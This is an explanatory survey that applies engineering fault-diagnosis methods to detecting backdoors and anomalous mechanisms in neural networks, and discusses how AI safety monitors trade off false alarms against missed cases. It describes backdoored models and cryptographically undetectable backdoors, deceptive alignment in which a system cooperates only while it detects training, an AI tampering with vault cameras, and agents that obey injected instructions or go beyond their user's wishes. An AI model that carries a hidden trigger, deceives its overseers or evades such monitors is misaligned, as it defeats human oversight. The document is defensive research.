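Some systems produce a record of events rather than numerical readings. In 1995, Sampath and colleagues introduced a widely used definition of diagnosability for such systems. A fault is diagnosable if its occurrence always becomes certain within some fixed number of further events, meaning that every sequence of events that fits the record by then contains the fault.

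Suppose a pump's log records "start", "flow" and "stop", but not whether a valve has stuck. A working pump repeats these events in order, while a pump with a stuck valve skips "flow". If the valve sticks just after the water has flowed, the log continues with "stop", "start", "stop", and the missing "flow" proves the fault. If it sticks at any other point, the proof comes sooner, so the fault is diagnosable within three events.

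If "flow" is also missing from the log when the tank is empty, the fault is no longer diagnosable. However long the log gets, it could have come from a working valve and an empty tank.

For a system with a finite number of states, a computer can check whether a fault is diagnosable by searching for two sequences that produce the same record, one with the fault and one without, and following them side by side. If they stay indistinguishable for more steps than there are pairs of states, some pair must have occurred twice, and the system could repeat the steps in between forever. The fault is diagnosable if no such loop exists. *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (Cassez, 2009) shows that it is therefore enough to check whether the fault can always be detected within a bounded delay, and proves a similar result for systems whose behaviour depends on clocks.

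If a fault is not diagnosable, the best possible answer may be a list of explanations. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* gives a real example from an employment database. One worker's record shows a job that started, ended, changed its type and ended again. The "change" may have been a second start with the same employer, or the first ending may be an error and a detail of the later entries may also be wrong. The record doesn't contain enough information to tell which explanation is right, so the program has to return every minimal explanation and leave the choice to a person.

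A backdoor is not diagnosable from a network's outputs in this sense. The fault exists from the end of training, but the outputs can look normal for any number of inputs until one contains the trigger. Mechanistic anomaly detection therefore judges each input separately, and has to do so from one run of the network, because the harm could be done before later evidence arrives.

### Checksums for matrix multiplication

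Engineers already have a classical guarantee for detecting one kind of fault in neural networks, errors in matrix multiplication. These multiplications make up most of a network's computation, and the rules of arithmetic determine the correct product. In 1984, Huang and Abraham proposed checking such products with sums in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations*.

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C should have the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The column sums of C must equal the column sums of A multiplied by B:

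(4, 6) × B = (4 × 5 + 6 × 7, 4 × 6 + 6 × 8) = (62, 72).

The row sums of C must equal A multiplied by the row sums of B, which are 11 and 15:

(1 × 11 + 2 × 15, 3 × 11 + 4 × 15) = (41, 93).

If a defective chip outputs 45 instead of 43, the first column adds up to 64 and the second row to 95. Both sums are 2 too high, so a single error must lie where that column and row meet, and subtracting 2 corrects it. The differences are residuals, and locating the error from them is fault isolation.

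The check adds little computation for large matrices. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the usual way takes n³ multiplications, while calculating both sets of expected sums takes only 2n². With n = 4,096, that is less than a thousandth of the work.

Some errors cancel in these sums too. If the chip output the rows (20, 21) and (42, 51), every entry would be wrong by 1, but all the row and column sums would be right. Freivalds showed in the 1970s that random weights can catch such errors. If a program multiplies each column by a randomly chosen 0 or 1 before adding, any wrong product fails the check with a probability of at least one half. After twenty independent checks, the chance of missing the error is less than one in a million.

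That guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. The number format bfloat16, which is common in language models, can store numbers between 32 and 64 only in steps of 0.25. If a program adds up 4,000 such numbers, the rounding errors typically total 4 or 5, so an error of 2 in a single entry would not stand out. Checking the results before they are rounded helps, because chips often keep more digits at that stage. Even then, the check needs a tolerance and can miss errors smaller than it. The errors that ruin a calculation are usually the largest ones, so missing small errors matters less.

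*ATTNChecker* (Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses checksums to protect the attention calculation while a language model is being trained. In the paper's tests, it detected and corrected all the extreme errors, such as values that had become infinite, and slowed training by about 7% on average.

Checksums need no fault model, and they work on networks that nobody understands. But they catch only arithmetic errors, so they can't detect a backdoor in a network that the chip computes correctly.

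### Sharp and flat directions

The closest thing to a detectability condition for anomalous mechanisms comes from Keenan and colleagues. Their influence method requires small random changes to the weights to affect the losses of trusted and backdoored cases differently, and they derived the condition to explain why this should happen.

A direction in weight space is sharp if changing the weights along it quickly raises the trusted loss, and flat if the loss hardly changes. A backdoor has to leave the network's ordinary behaviour intact, or ordinary tests would catch the attacker. Keenan and colleagues therefore expect backdoors to depend mostly on flat directions.

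Let λᵢ be the curvature of the trusted loss along direction i, which is large for a sharp direction. The random changes in that direction have a variance of about

σᵢ = 1/(βλᵢ + γ),

where β determines how strongly the method favours a low loss and γ how strongly it pulls the weights back to their original values. The changes are therefore larger in flat directions. Now let gᵢ be the slope of one case's loss along direction i, and hᵢ the slope of another's. For small changes, the correlation between the two losses is approximately

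ρ = Σσᵢgᵢhᵢ / √(Σσᵢgᵢ² × Σσᵢhᵢ²).

If one loss has slopes only in sharp directions and the other only in flat directions, each product gᵢhᵢ is zero, so the correlation is also zero.

In real networks the directions overlap. Keenan and colleagues therefore look at each case's gradient energy, the squares of its slopes, and at the share μᵢ that lies in each direction. They assume that the slopes of any two cases have the same sign in every direction. The correlation then depends only on the shares:

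ρ = B(μ, ν) / √(S(μ)S(ν)),

with B(μ, ν) = Σσᵢ√(μᵢνᵢ) and S(μ) = Σσᵢμᵢ. Here ν contains the shares of the second case, B measures how much the two cases overlap, and S is large for a case whose energy lies mostly in flat directions.

Detection works if a clean case c correlates more strongly with a trusted case t than a backdoored case b does:

B(t, c)/√S(c) > B(t, b)/√S(b).

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

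R²A > 1, where R = B(t, c)/B(t, b) and A = S(b)/S(c).

R compares the overlaps, and A compares how far the two cases depend on flat directions. If the backdoored case shares no directions with the trusted one, R is infinite and detection is easy, but less separation can be enough. Take a network with one sharp direction, where σ is 1, and one flat direction, where σ is 4:

| Case | Sharp share | Flat share | S | Overlap with trusted case | Correlation with trusted case |
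|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | – | – |
| Clean | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.41 | 0.98 |
| Backdoored | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 1.50 | 0.68 |

The backdoored case has a slightly larger overlap than the clean one, so R² is only 0.89. But A is 3.7/1.6 = 2.31, which makes R²A about 2.06. The condition holds, and the correlations differ clearly.

To test the idea, Keenan and colleagues trained a network with about 12,500 weights to recognise small images of handwritten digits, then added a backdoor triggered by a faint noise pattern. The network was small enough for them to calculate the curvature in every direction. When they ordered the directions from sharpest to flattest, the first 208 contained 90% of the gradient energy of clean images, compared with the first 1,605 for backdoored images. The weight change that created the backdoor also lay mostly in flat directions, as expected.

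R²A was 1.15, which narrowly satisfies the condition. If all the slopes had the same sign, the correlation would be only about 7% higher for clean images than for backdoored ones, because √1.15 is about 1.07. The slopes had mixed signs, which helped here because the slopes for clean images tended to have the same sign as those for trusted images, while the agreement between backdoored and trusted images was weaker.

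The derivation also assumes a regular model, in which the trusted loss curves upward in every direction from the trained weights. Real networks are singular. For example, if part of a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, the weights 2 and 3 give the same result as 1 and 6, so the weights can move along a curve without changing the network's behaviour. The trusted loss is flat along this curve, so the formula for σᵢ is not strictly valid. Keenan and colleagues present the derivation as geometric intuition and say that its assumptions still need to be checked on larger models. The method samples weights directly and does not need the formula.

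A more basic limitation is that the argument for flat directions applies only to mechanisms that do little for trusted cases. A network that used its ordinary planning ability for a new and harmful purpose might depend largely on the same sharp directions as its normal behaviour. R²A could then fall below 1, and nobody could calculate its value beforehand without an example of the anomaly.

### Theorems on backdoor defence

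Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when any detector could succeed, whatever it measures. They consider functions that turn a string of n bits into a 0 or a 1, and define a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a normal function f from some class of functions, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
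3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which.

The defender can examine the function's full description and run it on as many inputs as time allows. This setup corresponds to checking one input while the network is in use. Without a suspicious input to check, detection can be infeasible. Christiano and colleagues cite a 2022 result in which Goldwasser, Kim and others used cryptography to build backdoored models that no efficient test can distinguish from clean ones, even with full access to the weights.

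The random choice of the trigger is essential. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If the attacker knew the trigger from the start, f could output 1 on the trigger and f* could output 1 on some other random input. In both versions of the game, the defender would receive a function with one special input, together with a different input on which the function outputs 0. The defender could not distinguish the two versions and could only guess.

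With a random trigger and unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning depends on the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number d of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance is the larger of one half and 1 minus a constant multiple of dε, so the defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

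The defender can win by learning a replacement for the suspicious function. The defender runs the suspicious function on a random sample of inputs and uses only those answers to predict its answer on the input being tested. If ε is small, a modest sample probably contains no input on which f and f* differ, so the prediction follows the normal function. The defender repeats this with many samples, takes a majority vote and raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer. With d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, the proof guarantees a success rate of about 98.5%.

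The limit on ε is also necessary. An attacker can choose d inputs to which the class can assign any combination of answers, pick the answers of f at random, and change only the answer on the trigger. This backdoor affects 1/d of the inputs, and because the new answer looks as random as the old one, nothing distinguishes the backdoored function from a normal one.

This condition is hard for a neural network to meet, because the VC dimension is usually at least about as large as the number of weights. For a network with eight billion weights, the theorem guarantees success only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one in eight billion inputs. A trigger such as "the user is a software engineer" is much more common than that. However, the theorem covers the worst function in the class, and a trained network may be much easier to defend.

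The learning strategy also takes exponential time in general. Christiano and colleagues prove that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. Learning efficiently here means finding a function that is probably almost right in polynomial time. They also show that the reverse does not hold by constructing a class of functions that is easy to defend but hard to learn, though their proof gives the functions access to a shared source of random answers.

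They prove that no efficient defence exists for circuits of polynomial size, a class that includes almost any practical computation. The proof relies on two standard cryptographic assumptions, including that efficient obfuscation is possible. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The attacker in the proof changes the answer on a single input out of 2ⁿ, and no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because ε is so small. The circuit contains the evidence, but finding it would take too long. Classical detectability conditions don't account for computation time, since evaluating a residual takes only a few calculations.

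Their most encouraging result is for decision trees. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, following branches until it reaches a leaf that gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the steps to the leaf and flag the input if there are too many.

An example shows why this works. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor affects at most one input in 2⁴⁰. A random input reaches any particular leaf 20 or more steps down with a probability of at most 1 in 2²⁰, so the chance that it reaches any leaf that deep is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. Suppose also that the trigger takes *a* steps in the normal tree and *b* steps in the backdoored one. Every input that matches the trigger on the bits checked along either path also gets different answers from the two trees. These inputs make up at least 1 in 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ of all inputs,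 so *a* + *b* must be at least 40. Since *a* is almost certainly below 20, *b* is above 20. An alarm at 20 steps therefore misses at most 0.1% of backdoors and flags at most 0.1% of normal inputs.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function computed its answer without running it on other inputs. The defence resembles a residual because a simple internal quantity has a known normal range and a backdoor must push it outside that range. They have few other examples of mechanistic defences.

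Looking for gates that receive unusual pairs of values can miss a backdoor in a logical formula, where each gate combines two values with "and" or "or". Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample, found by Thomas Read, in which the backdoor changes the answer on only one input, but each gate receives every possible pair of values at least one time in eight. The same function can be written so that one part outputs 1 on only 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ inputs, which would be easy to notice. Whether the anomaly is visible therefore depends on how the formula divides the computation into parts, and a defender may have to rewrite the formula first.

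Backdoors are studied as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates while it detects signs of training and stops when they are missing. The analogy is weakest in its use of a random trigger, because the situation in which a deceptive system changes its behaviour arises from the system's design and training data. Learning a replacement model is also less reassuring against deceptive alignment, since a similar learning process produced the deceptive system. A mechanistic defence that identified the step where the system concludes it is not in training should carry over better.

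In another respect, real developers are better off than the defender in the game, because they can observe the whole training process. In the proof about circuits, the attacker builds the backdoored function from a secret key, and a defender who had the original key could easily detect the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest studying versions of the game where the defender knows more about how the function came about.

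## False alarms: noise, model error and harmless novelty

A detector that flags every case is useless, even though it never misses an anomaly. The fourth premise of the transfer is therefore that normal operation in new situations does not trigger the test. This premise can fail because measurements are noisy, the model of normal operation is slightly wrong, or the system does something new but harmless. Engineers have good methods for noise and fairly good ones for model error. Harmless novelty is harder to handle, because the test may have correctly detected a change.

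### Noise and thresholds

Suppose the readings from the same four sensors, which measure x1, x2, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, now contain independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The residual r1 = y3 − y1 − y2 combines three readings, so its variance is 3 × 0.1² = 0.03 and its standard deviation is about 0.173. If the engineer raises an alarm whenever r1 is more than three standard deviations from zero, noise alone sets it off in 0.27% of samples. At ten samples a second, that is about 97 false alarms an hour.

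The same threshold often misses small faults. An error of 0.3 in sensor 3 shifts r1 by 1.73 standard deviations, so noise has to add at least another 1.27 to trigger an alarm, which happens in only about 10% of samples. With a threshold of four standard deviations, false alarms fall to about two an hour, but only about 1% of samples reveal the error.

Adding tests also adds false alarms. If the engineer applies the three-deviation rule to all four residuals, at least one crosses its threshold in about 0.9% of normal samples, or about 320 times an hour.

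A false alarm can also spoil fault isolation. When sensor 3 fails, r2 should stay near zero because it does not use y3. If noise also pushes r2 over its threshold, sensors 1, 2 and 4 appear to form a conflict, and a fault in sensor 3 alone no longer explains every alarm. *A combined diagnosis system design* gives this as a reason engineers set thresholds high enough to make false alarms very rare. Some residuals then fail to respond to real faults, which makes it riskier to rule out a part on the basis of a small residual.

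### Adding up small deviations

A persistent error shifts every sample in the same direction, while noise mostly averages out. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, uses this difference. Let z(k) be the residual at step k divided by its standard deviation. The test computes

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + z(k) − c)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. A common choice for c is half the shift that the engineer wants to detect, which is 0.87 here. In normal operation z averages zero, so the sum tends to lose 0.87 at each step and stays close to zero. With an error of 0.3 in sensor 3, z averages 1.73 and the sum gains about 0.87 at each step. A second sum with the sign of z reversed looks for errors in the other direction.

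A standard approximation gives these results for the two sums together:

| Test | False alarms | Average delay for an error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Each sample alone, three deviations | 97 an hour | 1.0 seconds |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 14 an hour | 0.5 seconds |
| CUSUM, h = 6 | One every 2.3 hours | 0.8 seconds |
| CUSUM, h = 8 | One every three days | 1.0 seconds |

Raising h from 4 to 8 doubles the delay but makes false alarms about a thousand times rarer. However, CUSUM can miss a brief fault. A single-sample error of 0.6 crosses the three-deviation threshold about 68% of the time, but it adds only about 2.6 to the sum, far below a limit of 8. The calculation assumes that noise is independent from one sample to the next.

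This method only partly carries over to neural networks. Running a network twice on the same input produces the same activations apart from rounding, so repeating the measurement provides no new evidence. Anomaly scores do vary across normal inputs, and this variation resembles noise. Adding up scores over many inputs could show that a model has begun to behave oddly, but a detector that has to judge a single answer has only one score.

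### Thresholds that follow the model's uncertainty

Averaging does not remove an error in the model, because such an error also pushes the residual in one direction. Suppose the heater in the cold room warms the air by 2 °C an hour according to the model, but real heaters of this type differ from that figure by up to 10%. Let u be the share of the hour for which the heater is on. The residual is

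r = new temperature − old temperature − 2u.

If each thermometer reading can be wrong by at most 0.1 °C, a working system can produce a residual as large as 0.2 + 0.2u °C. An adaptive threshold equals this maximum, so it is 0.2 °C when the heater is off and 0.4 °C when the heater runs for the whole hour. A fixed threshold would have to stay at 0.4 °C to avoid false alarms, so it would miss a thermometer that drifts by 0.3 °C an hour while the heater is off. The adaptive threshold can catch this drift.

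Bounded-error methods extend this idea to a series of measurements. They raise an alarm only when no combination of values within the stated limits could have produced the readings. Suppose the heater runs at 85% of its rated power, warming the room by 1.7 °C an hour, and the thermometer happens to be exact. After one hour the thermometer shows a rise of 1.7 °C. A working heater could have produced any reading between 1.6 and 2.4 °C, so there is no alarm. After three hours it shows a rise of 5.1 °C. The range for a working heater is now 5.2 to 6.8 °C, so the method raises an alarm.

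These methods never raise a false alarm as long as the limits are right. An open window can cause one because the limits do not allow for it. The engineer could widen the limits to include open windows, but a weak heater would then be harder to detect.

Engineers can sometimes choose a residual that a known disturbance does not affect, as Eichler and her colleagues did with the detuning of the laser's cavities. In the cold room, an engineer could install a second thermometer and subtract one reading from the other. An open window cools both thermometers, so the difference stays near zero. But a broken heater does not change the difference either, so this residual can check only the thermometers. When no residual cancels the model error exactly, Lou, Willsky and Verghese choose relations that stay as close to zero as possible across a range of plausible models.

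All these methods require some knowledge of how the model might be wrong. An engineer can get the 10% figure from the heater's manufacturer, but nobody can supply a similar limit on how far a language model's activations may move when it receives a new kind of harmless request.

### False alarms in the 2025 diagnosis competition

Even in engineering, model error can be as large as the faults. *The DX Competition 2025 and Its Benchmarks* (Pill, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a task based on LUMEN, a German test rocket engine. Entrants received a simulator that reproduced the engine's measurements with errors below 10%, while the sensor faults they had to find changed a reading by up to 20%. The organisers tested the entries on a second simulator with slightly different physical parameters, to imitate the gap between a simulator and a real engine. False alarms matter in such engines.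 According to the paper, faulty sensors have stopped Space Shuttle ground tests, delayed launches and caused the launch abort of STS-51-F.

The clearest measured false-alarm rates come from the car-engine task that Coursey and colleagues won. Their autoencoder flagged a sample when its reconstruction error exceeded a threshold based on the largest errors in two normal drives. A filter then raised an alarm only once the autoencoder had flagged 80% of the samples in the last seven seconds.

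Like CUSUM, this filter reduces false alarms but adds some delay. The system raised no false alarms on the supplied recordings, but it detected the smaller of two leaks only in the last 14% of the time the leak was present.

In city driving, the false alarm rate averaged 52.6%. It was 39% in recordings with either type of pressure-sensor fault, 73% in those with an air-flow sensor fault, and 91% in a drive with no fault. Once the filter raised an alarm, it kept the alarm on for the rest of the drive, so the 91% rate resulted from a false alarm raised in the first tenth of the drive.

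The filter also makes the perfect detection rate in city driving less impressive, because a false alarm that starts before the fault counts as detecting it from its first moment. The entry still won, with 71.2% to the runner-up's 60.5%, because the score gave equal weight to avoiding false alarms, detecting faults and identifying them. Coursey and colleagues suggest retraining the autoencoder on the new type of driving, but point out that the next change of conditions could cause the same problem.

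### Conformal p-values

The engineer with four sensors could calculate the 0.27% because the noise had a known distribution. Anomaly scores from a neural network rarely follow a known distribution, but ranking them can still control the false alarm rate. A researcher sets aside n trusted cases that played no part in building the detector, and computes their scores. The conformal p-value of a new case is

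p = (1 + the number of those cases that score at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

If two of 99 trusted cases score at least as high as the new case, p is 3/100 = 0.03. If the researcher raises an alarm only when p is 0.01 or less, the false alarm rate is at most 1%, because a normal new case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 cases and so comes first with a probability of 1 in 100.

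Even a bad detector has a false alarm rate of at most 1%, though it misses most of the anomalies. This guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 cases is equally probable. If the trusted cases are easy questions and the new ones are hard, or if the trusted drives follow one route and the new drive another, the cases are not exchangeable and the guarantee no longer holds.

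Even a mild change in the data can raise a monitor's false alarm rate. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of harmless opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of messages from LMSYS-Chat, a similar collection that had gone through the same filters. Resetting the thresholds on LMSYS-Chat restores the 1% rate, but someone must first collect messages from it and check that they are harmless.

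The 1% is also an average over all the sets of trusted cases the researcher could have drawn. Any one set may lack high scores, which would make the threshold too low. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates how many normal cases are needed to be confident in a threshold. Suppose the threshold is the highest of m normal scores. It is too low for a 5% false alarm rate only if all m scores fall in the lower 95% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ. With 59 cases this is just under 5%, so 59 is the smallest number that gives 95% confidence. The same formula gives 299 cases for a 1% false alarm rate and about three million for a rate of one in a million. The cases must be independent, and future cases must come from the same distribution.

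### The clever defence

Resetting a threshold works when the new conditions will recur. It is less useful when each new situation is different, as may happen with a capable AI system that solves unfamiliar problems.

In the vault example, suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in any trusted case. The detector learns that the diamond normally appears on camera because nobody has touched it. Then a thief arrives and the AI system stops the theft with a clever defence, so the diamond is safe for a new reason. ARC concedes that anomaly detection "may work too well" here, because the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering with the cameras.

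False alarms can occur even when the situation is not new. ARC's algorithm flags an output as anomalous if an explanation can cover nearly all the normal behaviour without accounting for that output. In the earlier example, the shares were 0.7 for no attempt, 0.299 for a guard who stops the thief and 0.001 for tampering, and a tolerance of ε = 0.002 flagged only tampering. Suppose the explanation instead splits the guard's share into 299 ways of stopping a thief, each with a share of 0.001. The algorithm can leave out any one of them and still account for more than 0.998 of the normal behaviour. It therefore flags every case in which a guard stops a thief, which is 29.9% of the total.

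The vault is the same, and only how finely the explanation divides the guard's work has changed. Besides preparing a cleaner trusted set, ARC suggests having the AI system choose plans so that the reasons for success occur in roughly their usual proportions. This restricts the system to familiar kinds of plan.

Christiano thinks the method could be useful even with this restriction, because a system may find solutions that are beyond human ability but still protect the diamond in a familiar way. If the worry is that a model may suddenly turn on its users, it may also be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people check it. His main reply to false alarms, however, is to use more than one sensor.

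### Two sensors with a common cause

Suppose a camera watches the diamond and a pressure plate sits under it. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or if a clever defence stops a thief, the diamond is safe and its safety makes both readings look right. If a thief tampers with the sensors, the tampering makes the readings look right instead. Christiano therefore proposes finding the earliest point where the causes of the two normal readings meet, and checking whether the causes in a new case also pass through that point.

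ARC's algorithm adds this as an extra condition. The detector still searches for an explanation that covers nearly all the normal behaviour but as little as possible of the new case. The behaviour to explain is now that both sensors look right together. The extra condition is that the explanation must also account for each sensor's reading separately in the new case.

An explanation of why the sensors usually agree must include the link from the diamond's safety to both readings. In the new case, where the clever defence protects the diamond, an explanation of either reading must include the link from the defence to the diamond's safety. Together, these links also explain why the sensors agree in the new case, so there is no alarm.

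With tampering, the explanation can link the thief separately to the camera and to the plate but leave out how the thief's actions make the two readings agree, because that effect plays almost no part in the trusted cases. The agreement is then unexplained in the new case, and the detector raises an alarm.

The proposal resembles the engineers' use of redundant sensors, except that it involves checking why the sensors agree rather than whether they do. It requires explanations that separate these links, and ARC had mostly set the proposal aside until it knew more about what its explanations would look like.

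### Nanobots and fragile tampering

Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, doubts that any definition can accept harmless novelty but reject tampering. In his example, a thief sends a swarm of nanobots, a technology absent from the trusted set, to carry off the diamond. The AI system builds its own swarm and shoots down the thief's, and the diamond falls back into place without having left the vault. It is hard to say whether the diamond stayed there "for the usual reason".

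Matolcsi's former colleagues agreed that such cases would cause false alarms, but expected them to be rarer than he did. He suspected that a thief with a slightly different drill might be enough to cause one. He also noted that the disagreement was hard to settle because no working algorithm existed.

ARC's proposed solution, as he describes it, relies on tampering being fragile. Suppose the AI system plans to feed false pictures to two cameras after the diamond has gone. If it carries out only half the plan, one camera shows the diamond and the other shows an empty vault. If it carries out only half of an honest plan to protect the diamond, the diamond may be lost, but the cameras will still agree. A detector could therefore leave out different parts of a plan and predict what the cameras would show. If some incomplete version gives contradictory pictures, the plan probably involves tampering.

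Matolcsi likes the idea but has several doubts. A plan with n actions has 2ⁿ incomplete versions, though he expects an efficient search could deal with this. A harder case is a system that hires people to tamper with the cameras. The cameras never disagree, because all of the tampering depends on the hiring and is left out or kept with it. ARC might instead leave out parts of the explanation, such as "the hired people will tamper with the second camera". But an explanation of an honest defence also contains facts such as "gravity is constant", and Matolcsi does not know what a detector should predict when that fact is left out.

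The proposal can also raise a false alarm. Suppose a thief wants to steal the diamond and tamper with both cameras, and the AI system protects all three. If the detector leaves out the steps that protect the diamond and the second camera, the first camera would show an empty vault and the second a false picture of the diamond. These pictures contradict each other, so the detector flags an honest defence. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts this weakness and has no solution yet.

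### Rare anomalies

The tolerable false alarm rate depends on how rare the anomalies are. Suppose one case in a million is anomalous, and a detector catches 95% of anomalies with a false alarm rate of 1%. In a million cases, it raises an average of 0.95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A reviewer would therefore check about 10,500 false alarms for each anomaly caught, which takes about 175 hours at one minute per alarm. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in a million.

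Rarity causes problems even when harmful cases are much more common than one in a million. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial service that checks text for six kinds of harm. Based on the error rates in that test, if 1% of messages were harmful, only 18% to 36% of the service's flags would be correct in three of the categories. In the other three, it flagged no harmless text, but each category had at most 118 harmless examples, so a false alarm rate of 3.2% is still possible. At that rate, only one flag in five would be correct. The harmless examples were meant to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary traffic might cause fewer false alarms.

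The AUROC does not show how a detector performs at a low false alarm rate. Suppose one detector scores 90% of anomalies above every normal case and the other 10% below every normal case. Its AUROC is 0.90, and it can catch 90% of anomalies with no false alarms. Another detector scores every anomaly above 95% of normal cases but below the remaining 5%. Its AUROC is higher, at 0.95, but it catches no anomalies at a false alarm rate of 1%.

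Gao found an almost equally extreme case in a real monitor, which used a model's activations to predict whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The monitor's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. That was slightly fewer cases than the 40 Gao had required in advance. When Gao set thresholds for a 10% false alarm rate, two versions of the monitor had actual rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. In two other tests, monitors with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 caught 64% and 72% of positive cases at the 5% setting, so activation monitors do not always fail at low false alarm rates.

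Scores that depend on one chosen threshold, such as the F1 score, can be similarly misleading. F1 combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of flags that are correct. In *Iris Content Guard* (2026), two models had nearly equal F1 scores on harmful requests, 88.8% and 88.5%. With thresholds that flagged at most 5% of safe requests, one caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and the other 46.6%. If researchers choose the threshold that gives the best score on labelled test data, the result is also too optimistic for someone without labelled anomalies.

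### Monitors in use

AI companies already run monitors on real traffic. These mostly look for predefined kinds of harm, which is easier than flagging any unusual mechanism, but they show what false alarm rates are achievable and how developers handle false alarms.

Google DeepMind uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect when users ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Such requests look much like ordinary defensive security work, so Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, gave the most weight to false alarms when they chose thresholds. They found that one existing type of probe, trained on short prompts, raised too many alarms on long ones, and they designed new types to avoid this. They also had a full language model judge the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain. The combination made fewer errors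 than either alone, though the difference was uncertain.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports a probe that caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the work of AI agents, at a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. The probe's accuracy was still improving after training on a million labelled passages, but a detector of unforeseen anomalies has no such labels to train on.

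The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Claude Code is a programming agent that normally asks for permission before it runs a command. Users approved 93% of these requests, and many stopped reading them closely, so the frequent alarms had weakened the human check. In auto mode, a language model reviews risky actions instead. A quick first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first has blocked:

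| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The false alarm rate comes from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents. The rate of missed dangerous actions is much less certain because it comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the share of dangerous actions missed.

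Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions has a 55% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, if false alarms are independent. Gao makes the same point about monitors that check an agent repeatedly, where a 5% false alarm rate per check gives a 40% chance of a false alarm in ten checks. Anthropic limits the disruption from each false alarm. The agent receives the reason its action was blocked and tries another way, and a person steps in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In August 2026, after a study with 1,053 paid testers and other checks, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that the monitor did at least as well as manual review on every measure. Similarly, OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents can pause a session, and the user can resume it after a false alarm.

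This solution works better for blocked commands than for the vault. A programming agent can usually find another route after a false alarm, but if the detector blocks a clever defence during a robbery, the delay may let the robber take the diamond.

OpenAI also monitors its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that over five months and tens of millions of sessions, the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. That is at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 sessions, and many of these came from deliberate tests by staff. The monitor caught every incident that employees had reported separately. But it is unknown how many incidents both the monitor and employees missed, so these figures do not give a detection rate.

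## Missing fault models: anomalies nobody has described

AI companies' monitors mostly look for kinds of harm that someone has described in advance. The fifth premise is that a detector can work without such descriptions. Model-based diagnosis can detect a mismatch without them, but explaining it is harder. A program with no information about how parts fail can propose faults that no engineer would take seriously, and by 1989 researchers were adding fault models to their programs.

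### A dead battery and a lit bulb

Suppose three bulbs are connected in parallel to one battery. Bulbs 1 and 2 are dark and bulb 3 is lit. Most people would conclude that bulbs 1 and 2 have burnt out. *"Physical Negation": Integrating Fault Models into the General Diagnostic Engine* (Struss and Dressler, 1989) uses such a circuit to criticise GDE, de Kleer and Williams's diagnosis program, because GDE also accepts a very different explanation.

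If we assume the wires are sound, the system description needs only two rules: a working battery supplies voltage, and a working bulb lights exactly when it has voltage. If the battery and bulb 1 both worked, bulb 1 would be lit, so {battery, bulb 1} is a conflict, and so is {battery, bulb 2} for the same reason. If bulb 3 works, its light means there is voltage, so a working bulb 1 or bulb 2 would also be lit. Therefore {bulb 1, bulb 3} and {bulb 2, bulb 3} are conflicts too.

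The four conflicts have two minimal hitting sets, {bulb 1, bulb 2} and {battery, bulb 3}. In the second, the battery is dead and bulb 3, which is lit, has the fault of shining without electricity. The logic permits this because the description has no rule for what a faulty bulb does. Probabilities don't favor either diagnosis, since both get 49% if each part fails independently with a probability of 1%.

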